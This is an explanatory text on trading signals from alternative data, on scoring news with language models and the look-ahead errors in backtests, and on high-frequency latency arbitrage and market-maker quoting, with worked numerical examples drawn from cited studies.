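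The estimates that traders can buy contain large errors. Orbital Insight is a leading supplier, and its estimates missed the official total by 26 million barrels on average, or about 6%. US oil stocks usually change by only a few million barrels a week, so the estimates are hard to use unless the error stays about the same from week to week and cancels out of the change. Mukherjee and colleagues' result suggests that somebody was getting usable weekly changes this way, or by combining several suppliers' estimates.

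Traders can track oil at sea as well as in storage tanks, because large ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and draft by radio. Draft is the depth of the hull below the waterline, and it increases as the ship takes on cargo. If a tanker's hull covers 18,000 square meters at the waterline, each extra meter of draft displaces about 18,500 more tonnes of seawater, so the ship must have taken on that much weight, equivalent to some 135,000 barrels of oil. By adding up the cargoes bound for a country, a trader can estimate its imports weeks before customs officials publish the figures.

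This calculation is easy to get wrong. Tankers pump out ballast water as they load, so the change in draft understates the cargo. Crews enter the draft by hand and sometimes forget to update it. Some crews switch off their transmitters or transfer cargo to another ship at sea, and some tankers change destination when someone buys the oil on the way. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the broadcasts near a coast, so an edge has to come mainly from handling these problems better than other traders. Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment covered tanks, so it does not show whether tracking ships is profitable.

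A trader may not need to follow every ship to estimate China's oil imports. Tankers from the Middle East to China converge on the straits around Singapore, so counting them there might be enough, much as a theater can count its audience at the doors instead of seat by seat.

### Card payments

A seller of card data starts with a panel, a group of people whose transactions it is allowed to use, such as customers of one bank or users of a budgeting app. The seller matches their payments to companies and calculates how much the panel's spending at each company has changed from a year earlier.

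The panel is never a fair sample of a company's customers, so the next step is to correct for this. Suppose a clothing chain makes half its sales to people under 40, but they account for 80% of the panel's spending at the chain. Younger customers are spending 10% more than last year, and older customers are spending the same. The raw panel shows growth of 8%, but the chain's sales are growing by 5%. If analysts expect 6%, a trader who skips the correction will buy the shares, even though the corrected figure is a reason to sell them.

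The correction works only for differences the seller knows about. If the bank behind the panel has been attracting richer customers, spending per person may rise at every shop in the data while the shops' real sales stay flat. Following the same people over time helps, until they move their spending to another bank's card. To estimate reported revenue from the panel, the trader must also allow for cash, foreign sales and goods that customers pay for in one quarter and receive in the next. Traders usually do this by comparing the panel with reported revenue in past quarters, which assumes that the relation will hold in the current quarter.

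Managers know more about current sales than any panel can show. *Do Earnings Have Information Content in the Era of Alternative Data?* (Ma, Mergenthaler and Pan, 2026) describes a study in which Blankespoor and colleagues used card sales to infer what managers knew about revenue during the quarter. Managers were less likely to disclose bad news early in the quarter, and they profited from the delay by selling their own shares. Card records therefore seem to have contained news that share prices didn't reflect, though we can't tell from this how much an outsider could have made from an imperfect panel.

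### Better forecasts of this year, worse forecasts of later ones

Car counts and card payments mainly help traders with a short *horizon* (the time between a trade and the price change it is meant to profit from). They help predict a retailer's next results but contain little information about its position in three years, which depends on decisions its managers may not have made yet. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2021), in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, argue that such data can make long-term forecasts worse.

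In their model, an analyst forecasts a company's earnings in the near future, $\theta_{st}$, and further ahead, $\theta_{lt}$. The two are related by

$$\theta_{lt} = \beta\,\theta_{st} + e_{lt},$$

where $e_{lt}$ is the part of later earnings that has nothing to do with the near future, such as the pay-off from a new product. The analyst can put effort into learning about $\theta_{st}$ or about $e_{lt}$, and more work on one makes work on the other more tiring. When new data makes effort on $\theta_{st}$ more productive, the analyst moves effort away from $e_{lt}$. If $\beta$ is large, the long-term forecast may still improve, because knowing more about this year also helps to predict later ones. If $\beta$ is small, it gets worse.

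To test this, Dessaint and colleagues used records from 1983 to 2017 to calculate how much of the variation in companies' earnings each American analyst's forecasts explained. Forecasts for less than a year ahead explained about 80% of the variation on average, and those for more than four years ahead about 31%. After 2000, the figure for one-year forecasts rose from about 60% to 70%, while the figure for five-year forecasts fell from about 40% to 30%. The number of companies selling alternative data grew rapidly over the same period, but so much else changed that this is only weak evidence that the data caused the shift.

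Their second test used StockTwits, a social network where investors post about shares. It started in 2009 and spread faster for some companies than for others, so some analysts gained more new data than others. For analysts with exposure one standard deviation higher, the share of variation explained rose by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for forecasts up to a year ahead, but fell by 1.5 to 1.9 points for forecasts more than two years ahead. The change was greater for analysts who followed more companies and so had less time for each, as the model predicts. These effects are small, and social media posts are very different from satellite images or card records.

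Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, found a similar pattern among American mutual funds, which, unlike analysts, have to trade on their forecasts. After a fund hired its first manager with AI expertise, its trades predicted changes in earnings over the next four quarters better than before, but changes nine to twelve quarters ahead less well. This was true even for shares that the fund held throughout. The arrival of satellite data strengthened this pattern among funds that used AI. Most of the study period, 2010 to 2023, came before chatbots and other generative AI were widely used.

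This complicates the idea that wider information is better. The earlier result that free information cannot harm a lone investor who judges its reliability correctly leaves out the attention that information uses up. The analyst in Dessaint and colleagues' model acts in her own interest, because the gain on near-term forecasts is worth more to her than the loss on distant ones, but the new source still leaves her knowing less about part of the company's future. The effect depends on attention being scarce, so it should be weaker for anyone who can add staff or computing power as easily as data.

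### What happens when rivals subscribe

By 2020 more than 400 companies provided alternative data, and investment firms were spending close to $2 billion a year on it, according to figures that Dessaint and colleagues quote. Early buyers of satellite counts were mostly hedge funds. Analysts and mutual fund managers held back, partly because the data was expensive and hard to fit into their existing work. Use has spread since then. *Alternative data goes mainstream as fund managers adapt* (Mitra, 2025) reports a survey in which 86% of respondents at hedge funds and other active managers planned to use more alternative data over the next two years. Two alternative-data platforms, Exabel and BattleFin, ran the survey, so it may exaggerate demand.

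In Katona and colleagues' data, share prices were slow to reflect the satellite counts. On average, satellite coverage did not noticeably change how much of a price movement came before the announcement rather than on the day. By the third year of coverage, however, prices were moving earlier, so early subscribers probably had an advantage for a few years before competition reduced it.

*Displaced by Big Data?* (Bonelli and Foucault, 2024) provides the best evidence on rivals. It tracked about 4,000 actively managed mutual funds from 2009 to 2020 and measured stock-picking by whether a fund held more of a share than the market did before the share performed well, after removing the effect of general market movements. This measure fell by about a third of a standard deviation once satellite counts became available for a company. The fall was about four times as large for funds based near a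 retailer's headquarters or main sales area. The number of funds holding a covered share dropped by about 20% relative to other shares, and some of the money moved to similar companies without satellite coverage.

Bonelli and Foucault could not see which funds had bought the data, so some funds may have gained from it despite the average loss. The losses were largest among funds that had relied on local or industry knowledge. Their managers probably knew much more about the retailers than car counts show, including their competitors and the local economy. But that knowledge became less valuable because it was largely a way of estimating sales, which the counts did more cheaply and for every region at once.

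Bonelli and Foucault also found that share prices moved less on covered companies' results, as one would expect if traders already knew more. Ma and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that share prices responded 29% more strongly to an earnings surprise of a given size after satellite coverage began, compared with other firms in the same industry. Both can be true if surprises became smaller but investors took each one more seriously. Ma and colleagues suggest that investors trusted reported profits more when they could check them against car counts. Consistent with this, companies restated their revenue less often after coverage began. In the Luckin Coffee fraud, outsiders used customer traffic and sales data to find discrepancies in the company's reported figures. For a trader, this means that coverage leaves less to predict but makes correctly predicting the remaining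 surprises more valuable.

Orbital Insight began selling its own parking-lot counts in 2015, using images from the same satellites as the first supplier. Katona and colleagues found that a trader with both sets of counts could earn more than a trader with one. This is probably because the two companies make partly different errors.

*Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) models a market in which some investment managers search through data for ways to predict returns, while others rely on expertise. In this model, more data always makes prices more informative, which can lower the managers' average performance.

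### Choosing what to measure

Most attempts to trade on alternative data seem to fail. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a research director at Acadian Asset Management, an investment firm, who put the failure rate as high as eight in nine. The successful cases had unusual advantages. The number of cars in a parking lot is closely related to a store's sales, and a tank's shadow shows almost directly how much oil it holds. In both cases a scheduled announcement soon corrects the price, so the trader doesn't have to wait years to be proved right.

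Mukherjee and colleagues got weaker results when they applied their cloud test to manufacturing in China, using eight cities in four provinces that produce 35 to 40% of the country's manufacturing output. Official figures again moved share prices more after cloudy months, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. One reason may be that monthly announcements gave them fewer cases to study. Another is that factory output is harder to see from above than oil in a tank.

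A trader needs very little knowledge of the world to use a car count, and no view on interest rates, elections or even fashion. The trader does need some understanding of how retailers make money to know that cars are worth counting, and to know when the count stops being a good guide, for example because customers have started to shop online. That understanding doesn't require modeling the rest of the economy.

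## News as a trading signal

News covers a wider range of information than most sources. A news feed can report a lawsuit, a drug trial or a war, while a count of parked cars measures only one thing. But news is also public and cheap, so some traders race to react to announcements within microseconds, and those who hold a position for hours or days have to understand the news better than others do.

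### From a headline to an order

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested whether language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, understand news well enough to trade on it. Their method, in a version they updated in 2025, shows the usual steps:

1. A news service records the minute at which each item appears. Lopez-Lira and Tang had 159,137 headlines about 4,123 American companies, from October 2021 to May 2024. About four-fifths came out overnight, before 9 a.m. or after 4 p.m.
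2. Software links the item to a company. They kept only items with the highest relevance score from RavenPack, a data supplier, which excludes companies that an article mentions in passing.
3. Software removes old news. They dropped an item if a similar event had been in the news during the previous 90 days.
4. A model scores the content. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, whether the headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. Good counted as 1, bad as −1 and uncertain as 0.
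5. Past data turns the score into a forecast. For overnight news, a score one point higher went with a return about 0.16 percentage points higher over the next trading day.
6. The trader places an order. The test portfolio bought companies with good overnight news at the opening price, sold those with bad news short, and closed both positions at the end of the day.

The scoring step has changed most over the years. In December 2023 a headline read "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". Both are American health insurers, and Cigna had been trying to merge with Humana.

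The oldest method uses a list of words marked as good or bad and counts how often they appear. If the list marks "buyback" as good and has no entry for "calls off", this headline gets a positive score for both Humana and Cigna.

Training a text model sets a weight for each word, based on past articles and the returns that followed. With made-up weights, "buyback" might add 0.4% to the forecast and "pursuit" another 0.3%, because takeover targets tend to rise, while "off" subtracts 0.2%. The model would forecast a gain of 0.5%, again for both companies. RavenPack's scoring tool, whose workings are secret, gave Humana a score of +0.65.

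GPT-4 classified the headline as bad for Humana, because the shares could lose the premium that investors pay when they expect a takeover. None of the other methods accounted for how losing a buyer affects the company for sale.

Researchers can also use a language model without asking it questions. *Expected Returns and Large Language Models* (Kelly, Xiu and Chen, 2024) forecasts returns with a statistical model fitted to the *embeddings* of articles, the lists of numbers that represent their text inside the language model. The economist Bryan Kelly (not the author of the Kelly betting formula) compares asking questions to fishing with a rod, and using embeddings to fishing with a net, which can catch patterns that nobody thought to ask about.

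The net needs a lot of past data. Lopez-Lira and Tang compared the two approaches by their *Sharpe ratio*, which is a strategy's average return above that of a riskless deposit, divided by the size of the return's fluctuations. The American stock market's annual ratio has been about 0.4 over the long run. Embeddings came fairly close to GPT-4 on 105,742 overnight observations (2.53 against 2.97) but fell well behind on 26,109 daytime observations (1.71 against 2.63). Lopez-Lira and Tang fitted a basic forecasting method to the embeddings, so a better one might narrow the gap.

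### What the headlines earned

GPT-4 classified overnight company news well. By the time the market opened, shares of companies with news it rated good had risen by 1.27% on average, and those with news it rated bad had fallen by 1.79%. Buying the first group and shorting the second at the previous day's close would have gained 3.06% a day on average and made money on 93% of days, but only someone who knew the news in advance could have done that. Traded from the opening price, the same portfolio gained 0.34% a day and made money on 58% of days. About nine-tenths of the price move happened before the market opened.

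The portfolio also replaced nearly all its holdings every day, both the shares it bought and those it sold short. If opening and closing a position costs 10 bp, trading costs on the two sides together consume about 20 of the 34 bp.

| Cost of a round trip | Left per day, roughly | Total return, October 2021 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 bp | About 700% |
| 5 bp | 24 bp | Over 300% |
| 10 bp | 14 bp | Over 100% |
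| 20 bp | −6 bp | Loss |

Much of the profit came from trades that are expensive to make. Short sales after bad news earned 26 of the 34 basis points. Among small companies, a score one point higher was associated with an extra return of 0.49%, compared with 0.09% among other companies. Stocks of the largest third of companies did not fall further after bad news.

Prices also adjusted faster to some kinds of news than to others. After earnings reports, new partnerships and drug trial results, no measurable movement was left to trade on. Prices moved more slowly after insiders' share dealings, dividend announcements and presentations at healthcare conferences. This is presumably because more traders are ready to act on an earnings report than on a conference presentation.

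The strategy's Sharpe ratio before costs fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang say the spread of language models may have made prices more efficient, though they call the evidence only suggestive. The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, too late to explain much of the drop between 2021 and 2022. The GPT-4 version they tested dates from March 2023, so the best returns come from a period when hardly anyone could have used it.

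According to Li's *Discussion* (2024), Kelly and colleagues studied a wider range of news, covering 16 stock markets and 13 languages. Larger models forecast returns better than smaller ones, and a combination of many models did best. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that earlier work as showing that prices take up to a few days to reflect news, and that a sophisticated investor could earn a small profit from the delay after trading costs.

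Didisheim and colleagues then found a much larger effect by removing the part of the news that other data already contains. They used 6.7 million Reuters articles about American companies from 1996 to 2022, and averaged the embeddings of each company's articles over a month. They then subtracted the part of these embeddings that could be predicted from figures investors already had, such as past returns and accounting ratios, and called the rest "pure news". The predictable part made up about 10% of the variation in the embeddings.

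Pure news predicted monthly returns more than twice as well as the original text, and the effect lasted up to 18 months. A portfolio based on it had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1, compared with 1.4 over the same years for the best of a large catalog of known stock market patterns. This fits the chain rule from information theory, under which a second source adds only the information missing from the first.

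The Sharpe ratio was 1.4 instead of 3.1 among companies above the median size on the New York Stock Exchange. The data ends just after ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show how much of the effect remains. Investors reacted too little to bad news and to news full of figures, but too much to vague warnings and to stories that attracted much attention. A trader who bought on good news and sold on bad would therefore have been wrong about some topics.

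### A false edge from evening headlines

Studies of news can report very different success rates depending on which price movements they count. GPT-4's success rate fell from 93% to 58% when price movements were measured from the opening price. In *Enhanced Financial Sentiment Analysis and Trading Strategy Development Using Large Language Models*, Kirtac and Germano (2024) reported that a language model predicted stock returns with 74.4% accuracy on 965,375 American articles from 2010 to 2023.

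A *backtest*, a test of a trading rule on past data, can easily start a trade too early. Suppose a company announces good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. A backtest that matches news to prices by calendar date pairs the headline with that day's closing price. It then simulates buying at 4 p.m. on news from 4:05 and counts the overnight price jump as profit. This error is called *look-ahead*, because the test uses information that did not yet exist at the time of the trade.

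Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how large this error can be while building a test for AI trading systems. The data covered 56 large American companies from January to November 2026. The rule was to buy a company's shares for one day after a headline reported that it had beaten forecasts or raised its outlook, and to sell them short after a headline reported a miss or a cut.

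| Profit per trade | All trades | The 178 headlines published after the close |
|---|---|---|
| News matched by calendar date, traded from close to close | 32.0 bp | 103.0 bp |
| News replayed by publication time, traded from the next open | −6.7 bp | −8.3 bp |

The calendar-date version used the same headlines, companies and rule as the other version, and made 444 trades. If each headline led to one trade, trades on the 178 evening headlines earned more than the rule's total profit, and the other 266 trades lost about 16 bp each.

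Companies often publish results after the close, so the error is worst for earnings news, which seems the most worth trading on. In Wang's three test periods (2020, 2022 and 2026), 39% of headlines with new facts about earnings came out after the close, compared with 1% of those about analysts' ratings. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date made bad earnings news seem to predict a further fall of 0.79% relative to the market over the next day. Measured from the next opening price, the fall was 0.08%, too small to distinguish from zero.

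Scoring news with the language model GPT-5.6 Luna worked slightly better than scoring it with a word list. The word list's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.005 with the next day's returns, measured from the opening price. Luna's scores reached 0.021, which is probably not just chance. But the set of highest-scoring shares changed so quickly that a cost of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have eliminated the gain.

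Even that may overstate the model's skill, because a language model can have learned the outcomes in training. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, how individual shares had moved during stretches of 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided both errors by using only news from after GPT-4's training data ended and trading at prices available after publication. Their profits don't contradict Wang's losses, because Wang studied only large companies and mostly different years.

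Faster trading might still be profitable. Wang found that shares of the ten companies with the most earnings and outlook news in 2026 moved 0.40% in the direction of that news within about an hour. A trader who waited that long and then held until the next day's close gained a further 0.41% on average after costs. With only 143 events, that gain could easily be luck, but it is too large to support the conclusion that no profit was left after the first hour.

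### Tomorrow's newspaper

A trader who had the news a day early would have no problem with timing. *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), by the investment firm Elm Wealth, describes the firm's 2023 experiment with this scenario. Elm Wealth ran it because Nassim Taleb, a writer and former trader, had conjectured that an investor who received the news 24 hours in advance would go bust in less than a year.

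Elm Wealth gave $50 each to 118 young adults, most of them studying finance at selective American universities. The players saw 15 front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, one from each year between 2008 and 2022, with market prices blacked out. A player who saw Wednesday's front page, which covers Tuesday's events, traded at Monday's closing prices and got out at Tuesday's. Players could bet on or against the S&P 500 index of large American companies and 30-year US government bonds, with up to 50 times their capital in each, or skip the day. Two-thirds of the days had a jobs report or an announcement from the US central bank, so the front pages usually carried news that mattered to markets.

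The players gained 3.2% on average, which is hard to distinguish from breaking even. About 45% lost money, and 16% went bust. They guessed the direction correctly on 51.5% of about 2,000 trades. They were right on 56.2% of bond trades and 48.2% of share trades, the latter slightly worse than a coin toss. Many also bet far too much. On about 30% of the days they traded, players took positions worth more than 20 times their capital, so a 5% move against them would have wiped them out.

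Five experienced traders who played did much better. They included the head of trading at a large American bank and the founder of one of the ten largest hedge funds that trade on economic news. The five were right 63% of the time, and all of them made money, with an average gain of 130% and a median of 60%. They passed up about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on others.

Elm Wealth attributes the difference mostly to bet size. But it also calculates that the young players would have gained only about 10% if they had made the same guesses with a sensible fixed stake. To match the experts, they would also have had to guess better or know which of their guesses were good. There were only five experts, they played without supervision, and they may have remembered some of the days because they had traded through many of those years.

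Elm Wealth later gave the game to four AI models and reported the results in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026). Over ten rounds, Claude was right 60.7% of the time, ChatGPT 54.3%, Grok 48.8% and Gemini 42.3%. A stronger version of Claude reached 67.9%, above the human experts. All four bet more than Elm Wealth thought wise, and Gemini lost about half its money. Elm Wealth told the models to reason without market data and checked the reasoning of all but Grok, but the models may still have remembered such well-known days. Every round also used the same 15 days, so the results are much weaker evidence than ten rounds on different days would be.

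### What the price already assumes

Several of the young players told Elm Wealth that the front pages would have been more useful if they had known what the market was worried about at the time. They knew what was going to happen but not what prices already assumed about it. As a rough approximation, the price moves by

$$\Delta p = \beta\,(a - e),$$

where $a$ is the actual news, $e$ is what the market expected and $\beta$ is how strongly the price responds to a surprise.

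Suppose a report shows 200,000 new jobs. The economy is stronger than traders thought if they expected 150,000, and weaker if they expected 250,000. Suppose also that the expected figure varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 80,000 jobs, and that the surprise, which is the actual figure minus the expected one, varies independently with a standard deviation of 60,000. The actual figure then has a standard deviation of 100,000. Someone who knows the actual figure in advance, but not the expected one, can explain only 36% of the variance in the surprise. The expected figure alone explains none of it, but the two together explain all of it.

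A trader also has to know the sign of $\beta$. When investors fear a recession, a strong jobs report is good for share prices. When they worry more about inflation, the same report can push share prices down, because the central bank may raise interest rates. Bond prices are simpler, since a stronger economy usually lowers them in both cases. This may be why the experts guessed bonds correctly 71% of the time but shares only 56%, and why the young players were also better at bonds.

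The analysts' consensus is a guide to expectations for company results. Elm Wealth mentions a group of traders who bought unreleased earnings announcements from the hackers who had stolen them. The traders were still wrong fairly often, but they made a decent return until the US Securities and Exchange Commission caught them.

GPT-4's judgment about Humana also relied on a guess about the share price. Losing a buyer lowers the price only if investors had already paid extra in the hope of a takeover. GPT-4 saw only the headline, so it couldn't check whether they had. A trader could have looked for evidence in how Humana's shares had moved since the first reports of Cigna's interest.

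## High-frequency trading: speed and the order book

Traders who react to prices instead of headlines don't have to work out what investors expected, because price changes already reflect how the news compared with expectations. S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, are contracts to buy or sell the index on a later date at a price agreed now. If their price jumps, a fund in New York that holds the shares in the index should soon rise by about the same percentage, and whoever buys the fund first can profit without knowing what the news was.

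*High-frequency trading* uses computers to send and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. Firms profit from it mainly through *latency arbitrage* and market making. Latency is the delay before a trader's message reaches the exchange, and latency arbitrage means being first to trade on a quote that public information has just made out of date. Market making depends on avoiding traders who know more.

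### The race to an out-of-date quote

SPY is the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500. At 1:51 p.m. Chicago time on August 9, 2011, the S&P 500 future suddenly rose by about 2.5 index points. One SPY share tracks a tenth of the index, so it became worth about 25 cents more. A race then goes as follows:

1. A market maker in New York is still offering SPY at the old price, which is now about 25 cents too low.
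2. The market maker's computer sees the future move and sends a message to cancel the offer.
3. At almost the same moment, other fast firms send orders to buy at the old price.
4. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message comes first, the trade goes through and everyone else is too late.
5. The winner can sell the future at its new price, so that a later fall in the index does no harm.

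Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found about 800 such opportunities between the future and SPY on an average day from 2005 to 2011. Most were much smaller than this one, with an average profit of about one cent per SPY share, but together they were worth roughly $75 million a year. Nearly nine in ten began with a change in the future's price.

Such gaps are unavoidable because the future and the fund have separate order books, linked only by traders' orders. In 2011, the correlation between their price changes was 0.98 over one minute, 0.10 over ten milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and 0.01 over one millisecond.

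### Why faster traders do not use up the profit

This pattern stayed profitable after many traders had found it, though such patterns usually fade. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, yet the typical profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell mainly with market volatility.

Cramton and colleagues explain that the prize depends on how far prices jump, which has little to do with how fast traders are. Suppose ten equally fast firms watch the futures price, and one of them is quoting SPY. When the futures price moves, the other nine try to trade against that firm's quote before it can cancel. Each of the ten messages is equally likely to arrive first, so the quoting firm loses nine races in ten. If all ten firms double their speed, each race ends sooner, but the odds and the prize stay the same. Every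 firm still has to upgrade, because a slower firm would stop winning. If fast equipment becomes cheaper, more firms join the race until the newest entrant only breaks even.

Unlike spending on research in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, spending on speed mostly determines who profits from information that everyone in the race already has. It makes prices accurate a few milliseconds earlier, which is of little use to anyone outside the race. Investors bear the cost, because market makers widen their spreads to recover what they lose in races.

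The two markets are about 1,200 kilometers apart, so even at the speed of light a signal needs 8 milliseconds for the round trip. Glass slows light by about a third, so a perfectly straight fiber-optic cable would need about 12. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which reduced the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. By 2013 microwave links, which send signals through the air, had reduced it to 8.5.

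Firms keep competing on speed even as they approach the limit set by the speed of light, because a firm only has to be faster than its rivals. Light travels 300 meters in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so the exact position of an antenna or a computer can decide whose order arrives first. Firms rent space beside exchanges and even on their roofs, and they build trading rules into hardware because software is slower.

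Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A firm with a lead of 100 microseconds would then benefit only if the news came in the last 100 microseconds of an interval, or about one time in a thousand. At other times the market maker could cancel its old quote before the auction. If it didn't, the fast firms would have to outbid each other, which would push the price to its new level.

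The profit from latency arbitrage therefore comes largely from the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time. A latency arbitrageur's edge comes from using public information to trade against a single quote, which may be out of date for only a few microseconds.

### How many races there are

Latency arbitrage was hard to measure because ordinary order book records don't show who lost the race to trade or cancel. The book doesn't change when an order arrives too late to trade, or when a market maker tries to cancel an offer that someone has already taken. Critics could therefore say that fast traders had rigged the market, while an industry lobbyist called widespread latency arbitrage a myth.

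Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used data that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. Britain's financial regulator, where two of them worked, obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for shares in the 350 largest British companies. There were about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days from August to October 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against the same quote, or to cancel it, at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

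The average share in the FTSE 100 index of the largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometers. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

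Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, but this figure depends on how close together messages have to be to count as a race. Allowing up to 3 milliseconds raised it to 44%, though a window that wide may include traders who weren't competing. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so the firms that won most often also lost very often.

The average race was worth about £2, or a little over half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change). Together, the races in one share were worth just over £1,000 a day. About a fifth of races lost money when Aquilina and colleagues valued them at the market price one second later. Even so, races are much safer than most high-frequency trades. The chief executive of Virtu, a large trading firm, said that 51 to 52% of its trades were profitable. Grinold's law implies that this small edge is enough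 if the trades are very numerous and largely independent.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share trading worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on the definition of a race. It assumes that race profits are related to trading volume and price swings in the same way elsewhere as in London, which they could not check. It also leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and options, where similar races take place. The data is old, but if Cramton and colleagues are right, faster equipment should not have changed the total profits much. The total does change with market conditions, and the estimate for 2020, when the pandemic caused heavy trading and large price swings, was $7 billion.

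These estimates cover what firms earn from races before paying for cables, antennas and engineers. They also measure what races cost other traders, which is about half a basis point on every trade outside a race. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that trading would be 17% cheaper without races. The six main firms accounted for about 80% of the volume traded against quotes in races but had provided only 42% of those quotes, so most of the out-of-date quotes came from the rest of the market.

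### How a market maker sets quotes

Market makers also face an older kind of adverse selection, from customers with private information. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that this alone produces a spread, even if market makers have no costs and competition reduces their expected profit to zero.

In a simple case of their model, a share will turn out to be worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. One trader in ten already knows which, and the other nine buy or sell at random. They arrive one at a time, each trading one share, and the market maker can't tell them apart.

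The selling price has to be the best estimate of the share's value given that the next customer wants to buy. One buyer in ten is informed and buys only if the share is worth $101. For the other nine, it is worth $100 on average. Therefore

$$\text{selling price} = 0.1 \times 101 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100.10,$$

and by the same reasoning the buying price is $99.90. Out of 1,000 customers, the 100 informed ones each cost the market maker 90 cents, while the 900 others each pay 10 cents more than a fair price. Both amounts come to $90. With a narrower spread the market maker would lose money, and with a wider one a competitor would offer better prices.

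Each order also carries a little information. After one purchase, the probability that the share is worth $101 rises from 50% to 55%, and the market maker moves the quotes to $100.00 and $100.20. If the share is worth $101, then 55% of orders will be purchases. The market maker becomes 95% sure of the higher value once purchases outnumber sales by 15, which takes about 150 orders on average. Glosten and Milgrom proved more generally that the estimates of market makers and informed traders converge over time.

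By then the market maker knows what the share is worth but not why, because a successful drug trial, an oil discovery and a secret takeover bid would all produce the same pattern of orders.

If 20% of traders are informed, the spread doubles, with quotes at $99.80 and $100.20. Some uninformed traders may then decide that trading costs too much and leave. A larger share of the remaining traders is then informed, so the spread has to widen again. Glosten and Milgrom showed that a market can shut down this way. Informed traders then stop revealing what they know through their orders, so the market stays shut until the information comes out another way.

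### Avoiding the informed orders

A market maker can earn more without learning anything about the share's value. Suppose two market makers both quote $99.90 and $100.10, and each faces 100 informed orders and 900 uninformed ones. One develops a way to withdraw its quotes just before half of its informed orders arrive, but it also misses a tenth of its uninformed orders. The orders it doesn't fill go to the other firm.

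| | Better-sorting firm | Other firm |
|---|---|---|
| Informed orders | 50 | 150 |
| Uninformed orders | 810 | 990 |
| Loss to informed traders | $45 | $135 |
| Gain from uninformed traders | $81 | $99 |
| Profit | $36 | −$36 |

The better-sorting firm gains what the other loses. The other firm would have to quote about 13 cents either side of $100 to break even with its new customers, while the better-sorting firm could break even at about 6 cents. The better-sorting firm can therefore offer better prices and take most of the uninformed business without knowing whether the share is worth $99 or $101.

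Orders on an exchange are anonymous, so a market maker has to infer which ones are likely to lose it money. A jump in the price of a related future is an obvious warning, as is a series of purchases on several exchanges at once, which suggests that the buyer is in a hurry. In the United States, many brokers send small investors' orders directly to market makers instead of to an exchange. Few of these investors know anything that prices don't already reflect, so market makers can afford to give them slightly better prices than the exchange does.

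A warning is useful only to a firm that can cancel its quotes before the dangerous order arrives. Market makers therefore have to invest in speed even if they never race to trade against other firms' quotes.

### Forecasting prices from orders

The sizes of the best offers already contain a simple forecast. Suppose traders are bidding for 900 shares at $9.99 and offering only 100 at $10.01. A modest purchase would use up the 100 shares and raise the price, whereas it would take a large sale to lower it. The *microprice* allows for this by weighting each price by the number of shares on the opposite side:

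$$\frac{9.99 \times 100 + 10.01 \times 900}{1000} = 10.008.$$

The estimate is close to the selling price, because that is the side likely to run out first.

Traders also look at how the book is changing. The standard measure is *order-flow imbalance*, which counts shares at the best buying and selling prices over a short interval:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{imbalance} ={}& (\text{bids added} + \text{offers canceled} + \text{market purchases}) \\ &- (\text{offers added} + \text{bids canceled} + \text{market sales}).\end{aligned}$$

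For example, in one second traders might add bids for 500 shares and cancel bids for 100. They might also cancel offers of 150 shares, add offers of 50 and buy 200 with market orders. The imbalance is 500 − 100 + 150 − 50 + 200 = 700 shares. Someone who watched only completed trades would see purchases of 200 shares and miss most of the change in demand.

Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010) tested this measure on American shares in *The Price Impact of Order Book Events*. Order-flow imbalance explained about 65% of the variation in price changes over the same interval, compared with 32% for the imbalance in trades alone, according to *Multi-Level Order-Flow Imbalance in a Limit Order Book* (2019), which extends the measure to prices beyond the best bid and ask.

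This explains price changes that have already happened, but forecasting is much harder. In a study of bitcoin, *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting*, Shabashev (2026) found a correlation of 0.20 between order-flow imbalance and the price change over the same interval. Imbalance at the best prices had a correlation of only 0.07 with the price change over the next fifth of a second, and zero with the change over the next second. By the time a trader can calculate the imbalance, the price has mostly reacted to it.

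### One model for hundreds of stocks

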